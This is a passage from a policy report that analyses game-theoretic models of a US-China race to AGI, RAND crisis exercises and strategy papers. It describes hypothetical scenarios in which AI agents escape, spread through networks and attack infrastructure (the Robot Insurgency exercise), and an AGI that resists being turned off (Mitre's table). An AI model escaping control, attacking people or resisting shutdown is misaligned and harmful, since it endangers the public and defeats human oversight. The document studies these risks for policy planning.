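Matheny argued in June 2023 that a major accident could make the United States lose its lead, and the model can also represent this argument. If racing causes accidents that set the racer back, *x* might exceed 0.5, and caution would then be the better choice against any rival. Abraham and colleagues consider a value above 0.5 generally unrealistic, though they list accidents and public backlash among the possibilities their model leaves out.

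### Repeated choices

Governments can change course from year to year, so the paper also lets the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round has a probability *p* of ending without AGI, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. A country's return for that round is *g* if both are cautious, *f* if it races alone, and *d* if both race.

If each country must pick one pace and keep to it, joint caution is stable when

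*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*f* − *g*).

With a 10% chance of AGI each year, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 9. If careful development earns 1 more per year than racing alone, perhaps because customers trust the products, the harm needed for cooperation falls from 16 to 7. If racing alone earns 2 more per year than careful development, the harm needed rises from 16 to 34.

Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. By their own formula, this is true only if *g* is greater than *f*. If racing is more profitable than holding back in the years before AGI, a longer wait makes racing more tempting. This seems quite likely, at least until someone has a serious accident, because companies that release a better model first usually win customers from their rivals.

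Cooperation becomes much easier if the countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, both are cautious until one races, after which both race for good. Joint caution is then stable when

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*g* − *d*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*f* − *d*).

The left side is the shared harm a country avoids by cooperating, plus any interim returns it would lose in a permanent race. The right side is what it gains from one round of cheating. If all the interim returns are equal, they drop out and the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With a 10% chance of AGI per round, a harm of 1.6 is enough, compared with 16 in the one-shot game, because a country that cheats gets only one round's head start and AGI will probably not arrive in that round.

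This assumes that cheating is discovered after one round. If it stays hidden for *n* rounds, the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*ⁿ)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), again with equal interim returns. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and *c* is 10, cooperation survives even if a sprint could stay secret for nine years. When the chance is 50% a year, cooperation survives one year of secrecy but not two. The ability to detect cheating, which Abraham and colleagues consider essential, therefore becomes more valuable as AGI gets closer, as does having an agreement in place early.

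A fixed deadline would be worse still. If both countries knew how many rounds remained, and each round were a prisoner's dilemma, neither would have any reason to cooperate in the last one. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the start.

### Does a lead make AGI safer?

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead also say that a comfortable lead would let it develop AGI carefully. The RAND model cannot represent this argument, because its payoff tables subtract the same harm, *c*, from both countries' payoffs whenever either one accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. In the model, therefore, American caution can never reduce the harm once China is accelerating, and the only benefit of a US lead in AI capability is the prize for winning.

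This seems inconsistent with the rest of the setup. Abraham and colleagues assume that only one country builds AGI, and that baseline development produces a less risky kind of AGI than accelerated development does. If the cautious country wins, the only AGI should therefore be the less risky kind.

The assumption makes more sense for some catastrophes than for others. Racing could start a war no matter who would have won the race, and a country that loses could still have built something that helps terrorists. But the risk of losing control of AI depends in large part on how carefully the winner built its system.

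What follows is this report's own extension of the model, not a RAND result. Suppose both countries suffer *c* only when a country that accelerated wins. A cautious country facing a racing rival then expects

*xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − (1 − *x*)*c*,

while joining the race still gives 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*. Caution is better once

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*x*.

| With *A* = 100 and *B* = 20 | RAND model, *x* = 0.3 | Extension, *x* = 0.3 | RAND model, *x* = 0.45 | Extension, *x* = 0.45 |
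|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing against a cautious rival pays if *c* is below | 16 | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| Caution against a racing rival pays if *c* is above | Never | 53 | Never | 9 |

If the potential harm is great enough, a country should be careful even when its rival is not. At *x* = 0.3, the harm must exceed about 53, two thirds of the difference between winning and losing. At *x* = 0.45, where caution slows a country only slightly, it must exceed only about 9.

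But the change can also favor racing. The value of *c* below which a country gains by racing against a careful rival rises from 16 to 23, because the racing country now escapes the harm whenever its rival wins. At *c* = 20, the extension turns the RAND model's coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Caution is harder to justify if a careful winner would prevent only part of the harm. If a careful winner would prevent half of it and *x* is 0.3, the threshold for caution against a racing rival doubles to about 107.

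A similar result follows if a second racing country adds to the danger. In the RAND model it adds nothing, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might create more risk than one, which would change the game. Suppose one racing country causes a harm of 25 and two cause 45. A country that joins the race would gain 16 but suffer an extra 20, so it would do better to hold back.

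In the column for *x* = 0.45, speed gives both countries less of an advantage than at lower values of *x*. The column does not represent a United States with a large lead, because the model is symmetric and *x* is the chance of whichever country is being cautious. When both race, each still has an even chance, whereas a country with a large lead would have a better one.

The model can represent a lead only if it gives the countries different chances of winning. Suppose the United States would win 65% of the time if both countries chose the same pace, and that being the only one to race adds 20 percentage points to either country's chance. If only China raced, the United States would win 45% of the time. Caution would then be the better choice for the United States once *c* exceeded 0.2 × 80/0.45, or about 36, which is lower than 53 but well above 9. If only the United States raced, China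 would win 15% of the time, and caution would be the better choice for China only if *c* exceeded about 107.

In this example, a moderate lead helps. At *c* = 40, the United States would be cautious whatever China did, and China's best response would then be caution too. Without the lead, both countries racing would also be a stable outcome at the same level of harm. The result depends on the United States using its lead to be careful and on both governments agreeing about the danger. American companies may use the time for other things, as the discussion of chip controls noted.

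*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger lead can produce a different problem. The paper studies a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and builds on several earlier models, including the RAND model. In this race, countries differ in strength, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Each country either pauses for maximum safety or races, which increases its chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

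In the game-theoretic analysis, two rival countries can be in one of four situations: both race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the country behind it races. In the last case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely, while the other country takes the risk of racing because it has no other chance of winning.

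This gap can be wide under their formulas. One example is a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about the technology, in which the leader would win 80% of the time if both sides followed the same policy. The leader should pause against a racing follower if a catastrophe would be at least 0.27 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The follower should join the pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.8 times as bad. Between these figures, a very strong American lead would give Washington a reason to be careful and Beijing a reason to take risks.

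Roussel and colleagues call the cautious choice a moratorium, but it is closer to careful development than to a ban, because in their model one country still wins when both choose it, and there is no risk. Their game also ends once one country has superintelligence, although they note that the loser might carry on and cause a disaster of its own.

The idea that danger depends on the winner's precautions predates both papers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Abraham and colleagues call foundational. In the model, each competitor chooses a safety level, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Its score is its capability minus that safety level, and the highest score wins. Every competitor therefore has a reason to cut safety a little further than the others, but a very capable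 one can cut less and still win.

Abraham and colleagues wanted a "mathematically neutral" model that people on both sides of the debate could use. Their mathematics is neutral enough, but they chose to impose *c* in every race, which favors one side by assuming away the main safety argument for staying ahead.

### Sabotage and first strikes

Countries in the Abraham model can only develop AGI faster or slower, whereas Root lets them interfere with each other. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

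In April 2023, Matheny suggested research on breaking other countries' models, which could well look attractive to one country acting alone. In Root's basic game, China has the same incentive, and both countries end up worse off than if neither had interfered with the other's work.

Root then adds complications one at a time: AGI might produce "wonder weapons," sudden breakthroughs that would give one side a decisive military advantage; the countries might play the game repeatedly; and either might strike first to stop the other. He finds that each complication increases the incentives to compete and the instability.

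A government might strike first if it expects waiting to harm it more than attacking would. If, to use invented numbers, it sees a 40% chance that its rival will soon have a weapon that would do it 100 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is 40 units. An attack on the rival's data centers that would bring it 30 units of harm, including the likely retaliation, then looks worthwhile. The rival can make the same calculation and may decide to attack first.

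Root's finding on repeated play is surprising because in the RAND paper from the year before, repetition was the best hope for cooperation. The two papers model different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Repetition helps when a country that cheats can expect punishment later. A wonder weapon might leave the victim unable to punish, and a country that expects this has little reason to wait for the next round.

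When Root includes cumulative existential and systemic risks in his work, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, he thinks they could create conditions for cooperation that supports nonproliferation. Even small risks add up over a long race. If the chance of disaster were 2% each year, for example, it would be about 18% over ten years. Nonproliferation may be a narrower goal than slowing the race, since two rivals can agree to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else while still competing with each other.

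Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "mutual assured AI malfunction," in which any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They compare it to nuclear deterrence. The threat is supposed to discourage the bid, so that no sabotage is needed. In Root's basic game, by contrast, both countries carry out the sabotage and lose growth as a result.

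Which of these is more realistic depends partly on whether governments can tell an aggressive project from an ordinary one. If they can't, they may sabotage each other constantly, and each act could look like preparation for war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the same RAND center that published the Abraham paper, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

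### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Several writers outside RAND deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then try to show that these assumptions make racing irrational.

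Some argue that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The country building it could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or thought it could still win the race. But a rival that didn't understand the stakes would not be racing, and secrecy on that scale is unlikely to last. If the race were close enough for the rival to think it could win, there would be no time for safety.

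The same assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous. An AI that could overpower any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, since slower progress would let other countries keep up, and control methods are most likely to fail when progress is rapid. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

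They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game in the RAND model. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses the usual order of the last two figures, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than one in nine likely to do the same. This is why they say verification could be far from perfect.

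The illustration favors their case because it makes cooperation five times as valuable as a successful sprint. Another example in their paper is less favorable. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cared only about survival would race to build it, even if it would welcome an agreement, unless it had some way to bring the 20% below 10%.

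A larger prize normally makes racing more attractive, but if Katzke and Futerman are right, the danger grows with the prize. Abraham and colleagues leave that link for future work. Suppose the shared harm, *c*, is always a fraction *k* of the prize, *A* − *B*. The size of the prize then cancels out of the RAND inequality, and the game is a coordination game whenever *k* is greater than 0.5 − *x*. At *x* = 0.3, for example, the harm only has to exceed a fifth of the prize. So even if AGI would be overwhelmingly powerful, it doesn't follow that a government should race to build it.

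*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar case with a simpler model. Each country either builds superintelligence or doesn't, and if nobody builds it, nothing changes. Whoever builds it has the same chance *r* of losing control. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss if control fails, building alone is worthwhile only when (1 − *r*)*W* is greater than *rD*. The prisoner's dilemma ends once

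*r* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

A 50% chance of doom is the right threshold for a stable agreement on AGI only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay makes this point in reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that a pact on AGI could not work like nuclear deterrence unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. He wrote that building AGI and using it are the same act, so the loser could not retaliate.

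How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't change that threshold, and the essay treats this as an answer to Ash. But it does change how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose the risk is 20%, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. A country should then hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% sure. If the risk is exactly 10%, it needs to be certain. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to want strong verification, even though it doesn't make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

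Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, objects on more practical grounds that an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because a country could easily break out of it and a rival that fell months behind might never catch up. In terms of the repeated RAND game, he expects *p* to fall so fast that punishment would come too late. The essay does not really answer this objection, because the countries in it choose only once.

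Other models produce a prisoner's dilemma because they leave out the risk of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The paper leaves out catastrophe on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one. The model may describe how some officials think, but it cannot show that their thinking is correct.

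*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include catastrophe and is still pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect a net loss, because coming second would be worse than coming first. The same thing can happen in the RAND model, as the example with *c* = 70 showed. The 2025 paper also argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a strong objection if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But in a coordination game, countries can stop racing without any change in the payoffs if each comes to expect the other to hold back.

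The coordination game seems the better description if AGI could be decisive and a rushed project carries a substantial risk of catastrophe. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a government could agree with everything Katzke and Futerman say and still race if it concludes that its rival is racing.

Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, then at *c* = 25 caution is worth 60 to the United States and racing 51. An American official who wrongly assumed that China was racing would compare 19 for caution with 35 for racing and choose to race, and China might then follow.

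Two of the same philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued the year before in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not be in a country's interest even on selfish grounds. Katja Grace, who has long questioned the arms race comparison, writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly." The one-shot RAND game excludes provocation because both countries choose at the same time. Suppose instead that China sees what the United States does and always answers racing with racing. Even at *c* = 10, where the original game is a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would do better by being cautious if China answered caution with caution at least 62% of the time.

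The two governments may also disagree about the danger, although Abraham and colleagues assume they share an assessment. If Washington put *c* at 25 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington, knowing this, would race too. Persuading only American officials of the danger would therefore not change the outcome in this model. This gives the United States a selfish reason to share some of what it learns about AI risks with China, including results that companies might otherwise keep secret.

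Finally, companies within each country also compete with one another. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model competition between firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). They find that firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are few enough of them, but that above a critical number they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Mergers, regulation of firms' resources and binding commitments can improve outcomes in some circumstances. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not by itself change the incentives of OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, so each government would also have to restrain its own companies.

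## Crisis exercises and simulations

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask people to advise the president during a fictional emergency involving advanced AI. Participants practice guessing what winning a race is worth and how much harm the race could do. The formal race models assume that governments know both, but officials in a real crisis would have to guess, perhaps within days.

Researchers were running crisis exercises decades before RAND used them to study AGI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, a study from the 1990s, researchers had used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before they applied them to attacks on information systems. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 sessions on AGI over the past year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours a session, that works out to 13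 or 14 players per session.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting and leads the discussion. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

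In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence and public reports about the crisis. The players ask questions, assess what the events mean for the country, discuss courses of action that their staffs have supposedly prepared, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis worsens or develops unexpectedly, and they repeat the process. They then look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

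A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare notes from several sessions to find the judgments on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks," they wanted ready. The analysts chose this approach because they doubt that Washington can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises and incidents instead. They may well be right about Washington, but their approach means that each exercise begins after the best opportunities for prevention have passed.

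### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six sessions of an exercise about a race to AGI. The sessions would have involved about 80 players in total if attendance matched the average implied by Girven's figures. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its technology has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI.

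Neither report proves that anyone has AGI or soon will. Chinese leaders could miss their deadline, and a company that wants government help has a reason to exaggerate. Players saw that they would have to judge these technical claims, and they wanted the government to get better at understanding advanced AI at home and abroad. The evidence on chips could help check the Chinese deadline, because if China is mainly short of chips, $200 billion will buy much less progress there in a year than in the United States.

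Players also debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give labs access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A lab with classified data would be a more attractive target for Chinese spies, so sharing such data would make the security measures discussed earlier more urgent.

The players' advice about China depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the advantage over China to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals, for people's longer-term security. The two concerns conflicted directly here, so acceleration belongs in the third group of the four-way test. Since the players all faced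 the same scenario, much of the disagreement probably came from beliefs they already held.

Players also had to judge whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage or only a brief one, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. Their answer affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable.

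### Beliefs about timing

Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

An invented example shows why people who expect AGI sooner may be willing to take more risk. Suppose an ordinary review of a new policy takes nine months and an emergency decision takes one. If AGI is 12 months away, the emergency decision gives the policy 11 months to work instead of three, nearly four times as many. If AGI is 36 months away, it gives the policy 35 months instead of 27, only about 30% more. The risk of a serious mistake in a rushed decision may be the same in both cases, but someone who expects AGI in 12 months has a much stronger reason to accept that risk.

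A false report of an imminent Chinese breakthrough could do damage even if nobody is close to AGI. Washington might abandon its normal checks, and Beijing might interpret the sudden activity as evidence that the United States was close to AGI. RAND's Breakwater, an April 2026 simulation of instability between the United States and China, also deals with how beliefs about when AGI will arrive change risk-taking.

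### An AI out of control

The Robot Insurgency scenario is about loss of control. It begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

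Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favored | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
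| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

Players thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Pacific while asking for its close cooperation against a rogue AI. They therefore put great weight on quickly finding out who was behind an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

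The phrase "attribution capability" understates the danger of a mistake. If an AI escaped and Washington blamed Beijing, the United States could end up at war with China over an accident that required China's help. Officials who think of AI mainly as a contest with China might be more likely to make this mistake. The exercise doesn't prove that they would, but it gives a plausible account of how loss of control could lead to war between great powers. RAND's papers usually discuss these two dangers separately.

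Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, players in all four sessions said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted Washington to set up a back channel with Beijing in advance, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger and have a way to coordinate.

Players still worried about China, and asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. They also wanted to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Some doubted that any response could still work, because the agents had spread so far.

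In every session, some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against such attacks, so they wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. An AI disaster might therefore lead governments to build more AI, at least for defense. This could be sensible if the defensive systems were reliable, but officials would be judging that in a hurry, just after another system had escaped human control.

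### A virus designed with AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on AI misuse, run in ten sessions with 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

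Players disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer," and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. These questions are probably connected. If AI mainly helps groups that could already make a biological weapon, intelligence agencies can focus on those groups. But if it allows many new people to make one, agencies can't watch them all, and limiting access to the models matters more.

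Players considered better surveillance and early warning of disease the most important capability. They also proposed more intelligence work and better monitoring of the spread of these weapons. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a brief secondhand summary, adds that the exercises suggested containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and that players consistently favored resilience, including more medical countermeasures.

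Disease surveillance belongs in the fourth group of the four-way test. It would save lives whether the virus came from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal, and it has almost no effect on who leads in AI. Restricting models is a harder case, because players also saw a tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. A rule that kept a capable biology model from terrorists could also slow American drug companies, and someone worried about the US lead would see that as a drawback.

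### Whether the type of crisis changed the response

In the scenario about a race with China, players disagreed over whether to pursue acceleration or entente. Players widely supported working with China in the escaped AI scenario and preferred defenses at home in the virus scenario. The type of crisis seems to have affected the advice, but different people played each of the three scenarios, so some of the difference could come from the choice of players.

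Robot Insurgency provides better evidence, because the same players advised the president before and after they learned the cause. Their interest in a coalition with China was conditional in the first turn and general in the second. But the scenario made cooperation unusually easy to support, because China was also a victim and working with it against the rogue agents did not require the United States to give up its lead in AI. The entente that some players proposed in Two Moonshots would have required the United States to give up that lead while the danger was still hypothetical.

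Officials who fear China have a reason to go faster before a disaster, when cooperation seems to have large drawbacks. If a disaster happens, they may agree at once that they need China's help, but by then it may be of little use. A back channel is one of the few proposals that avoid this problem, because it requires very little in advance and does not slow American developers down. It would need some safeguards, since each side could use the conversations to learn about the other's weaknesses.

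The investments that Robot Insurgency players wanted most were backup systems for finance, food and health care, and the ability to trace an attack quickly. These would help the country survive a cyberattack by China or by a rogue AI, so they are easy to defend on both grounds and belong in the first group of the four-way test.

### How much the sessions can tell a government

Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction, and the exercises are much better suited to preparedness. If experienced officials in all four sessions cannot say which machines the government could shut down, or how, that is useful to know whether or not robots ever attack Los Angeles. Repeating the exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, because RAND's researchers wrote it into the scenario.

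The exercise designers gave players some of the courses of action they discussed. The synopsis of the first turn of Robot Insurgency already mentions military responses and shutting down digital systems, so when players in every session considered a shutdown, they were partly reacting to the material and partly following their own ideas.

Smith and colleagues list no proposal to pause AI development or require safety tests before developers release new agents, even though the first turn asked players how to prevent future attacks. The players' ideas for prevention were mostly about the targets of an attack, such as putting shutdown switches in robots and other connected machines, and less about the companies that might build the attacker. This may reflect the format, in which security officials meet to manage an emergency, more than any considered opposition to regulating developers.

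The players were also unrepresentative of the people who would make these decisions. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of officials. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to other security agencies and people who had shown an interest in AI. A real Principals Committee could include several people who had hardly thought about AI, and they might be slower to believe that an AI had acted on its own.

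Nobody played the Chinese government in Robot Insurgency, so when players decided to cooperate with Beijing, nobody could refuse or ask for something in return, such as relief from chip export controls. The sessions can therefore show that Americans would want China's help, but not whether China would give it.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving players a way to trace the attack quickly. If those players were less inclined to prepare for war with China in the first turn, the case for funding this capability would be stronger. It would also be useful to vary the rogue agents' origin. Players who wanted to work with Beijing against an AI of unknown origin might be reluctant to do so if it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese officials might be just as reluctant to help with an American one.

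## Strategy papers: staying ahead, avoiding disaster and cooperating

Players in RAND's crisis exercises had a couple of hours to decide whether to counter China or work with it. RAND's strategists have given several different answers to the same question since early 2025. Many build on a list of five problems that Mitre and Predd published in February 2025.

### The five hard problems

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) presented the list of five problems to the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee that March. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He thought AGI plausible enough to plan for, although experts disagree about when it will arrive and what the world will look like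 afterward.

| Problem | What could happen | Mitre's example |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive military advantage | A cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in the same way |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes a country powerful | The balance shifts between forces that hide and forces that look for them |
| Empowered nonexperts | People with no training can develop dangerous weapons | A model becomes a "malicious mentor" to someone making malware |
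| Artificial entities with agency | An AI acts on its own, perhaps against its makers' intentions | An AGI escapes into cyberspace and, in the extreme case, resists being turned off |
| Instability | The race itself brings countries closer to war | One government misjudges another's progress and strikes first |

Two of Mitre's five problems, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, are mostly reasons to stay ahead of China. The other three, empowered nonexperts, artificial entities and instability, correspond to misuse, loss of control and war, the three routes to catastrophe that other RAND authors describe. Mitre gave each problem about a paragraph and did not rank them, so rivalry and loss of control appear as problems of the same kind.

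Two years earlier, Matheny had testified to the same subcommittee. His prepared statement recommended chip export controls and did not mention loss of control. Mitre's statement described an AI that humans could not shut down, but did not mention chip controls. It named China only once, as one of the places where companies are pursuing AGI.

This makes the testimony one of the clearest signs that loss of control had become a respectable subject for a defense committee. But Mitre asked very little of the senators. He suggested that the Pentagon use the five problems as a checklist for its next National Defense Strategy, and a checklist offers no guidance when two of its items conflict.

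### How easing one problem can worsen another

In a June talk to a Pentagon research program, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could unintentionally make another worse, according to SMA's summary, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

In a video that RAND published with his Senate testimony, Mitre said the government should experiment with military uses of AI and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". A country that searches for such weapons is less likely to be surprised by one. But Chinese intelligence might notice, and Beijing could not be sure the search would fail. Mitre had told the senators that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. So even a fruitless search could increase instability, and if Beijing responded with a crash program, Chinese developers would have less time to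 make sure they could control what they built.

Access to models creates a similar difficulty. If Washington restricts the most capable models, fewer nonexperts can misuse them, but fewer factories, hospitals and army units can use them. Mitre thinks this lost use matters a good deal, because military history suggests that adopting a technology well counts for more than inventing it. But rapid adoption also adds risk, because an AI that acts on its own can do more damage if the armed forces have already connected it to their networks.

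In the same video, Mitre asked the government to plan for two contingencies in particular, a loss of control and a Chinese breakthrough. Planning for both avoids having to choose between the two concerns in advance, but it doesn't settle which danger officials should accept more of before either contingency happens. His colleagues' later papers differ on that question.

### Winning several races at once

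In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre keep the language of competition but add safety to it. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's senior policy official from 2021 to 2023. The piece summarizes their *Foreign Affairs* article, in which they argued that the United States is in five races with China and that being first to AGI would win only one of them.

The other contests are over using AI in national security agencies, spreading it through the economy, supplying the rest of the world with AI infrastructure, and avoiding a "race to the bottom" on safety. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a much weaker position in the other contests. For instance, China has installed more industrial robots than any other country and offers cheap, adequate AI systems to the developing countries that American investors tend to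 neglect.

Their recommendations for the AGI race are the most familiar. They want Washington to help AI companies get computing power, data, talent and energy, enforce strict export controls, and improve security at labs and data centers. They credit the controls with part of the American lead. Elsewhere they recommend tax credits for industrial AI, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, and government-backed financing for digital infrastructure in poorer countries.

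On safety, the papers recommend crisis simulations and narrow cooperation with China, which could start with the two countries sharing information about AI incidents and good practice in safety and control. They cite as a precedent the guardrails that the United States and the Soviet Union built around their nuclear competition. That precedent is a little discouraging, because the two countries set up their first hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war.

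These safety measures don't match the problem that Kahl and Mitre describe. They write that competition tempts both countries to cut corners, but a simulation prepares officials for the consequences and does little to prevent the corner-cutting. They want the government to evaluate leading models for misuse, but they don't repeat Alstott's 2023 proposal that it should be able to hold back a dangerous one. Their advice on the other four races would give American companies and agencies more reasons to move quickly.

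Even the competitive recommendations conflict with each other. Strict export controls are meant to keep computing power from China, but competing over infrastructure means offering American cloud services in more countries. Chinese companies already rent a great deal of computing power abroad, and they could rent more from any new data center in a country with loose rules. Washington could reduce this problem by requiring cloud providers to check their customers, as Matheny and Alstott both recommended.

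### Competing on what is left after accidents

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026), another RAND researcher, asks what it would mean to win the five races in a world where AI often goes wrong. He argues that countries should try to maximize the net benefit of AI, meaning its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the next, people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices. Jackson points out that companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to these systems. For example, a hospital's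 AI purchasing agent might misread a delivery notice and order too much of a drug. The supplier's agent might then raise the price, and other hospitals' agents might start to hoard the drug.

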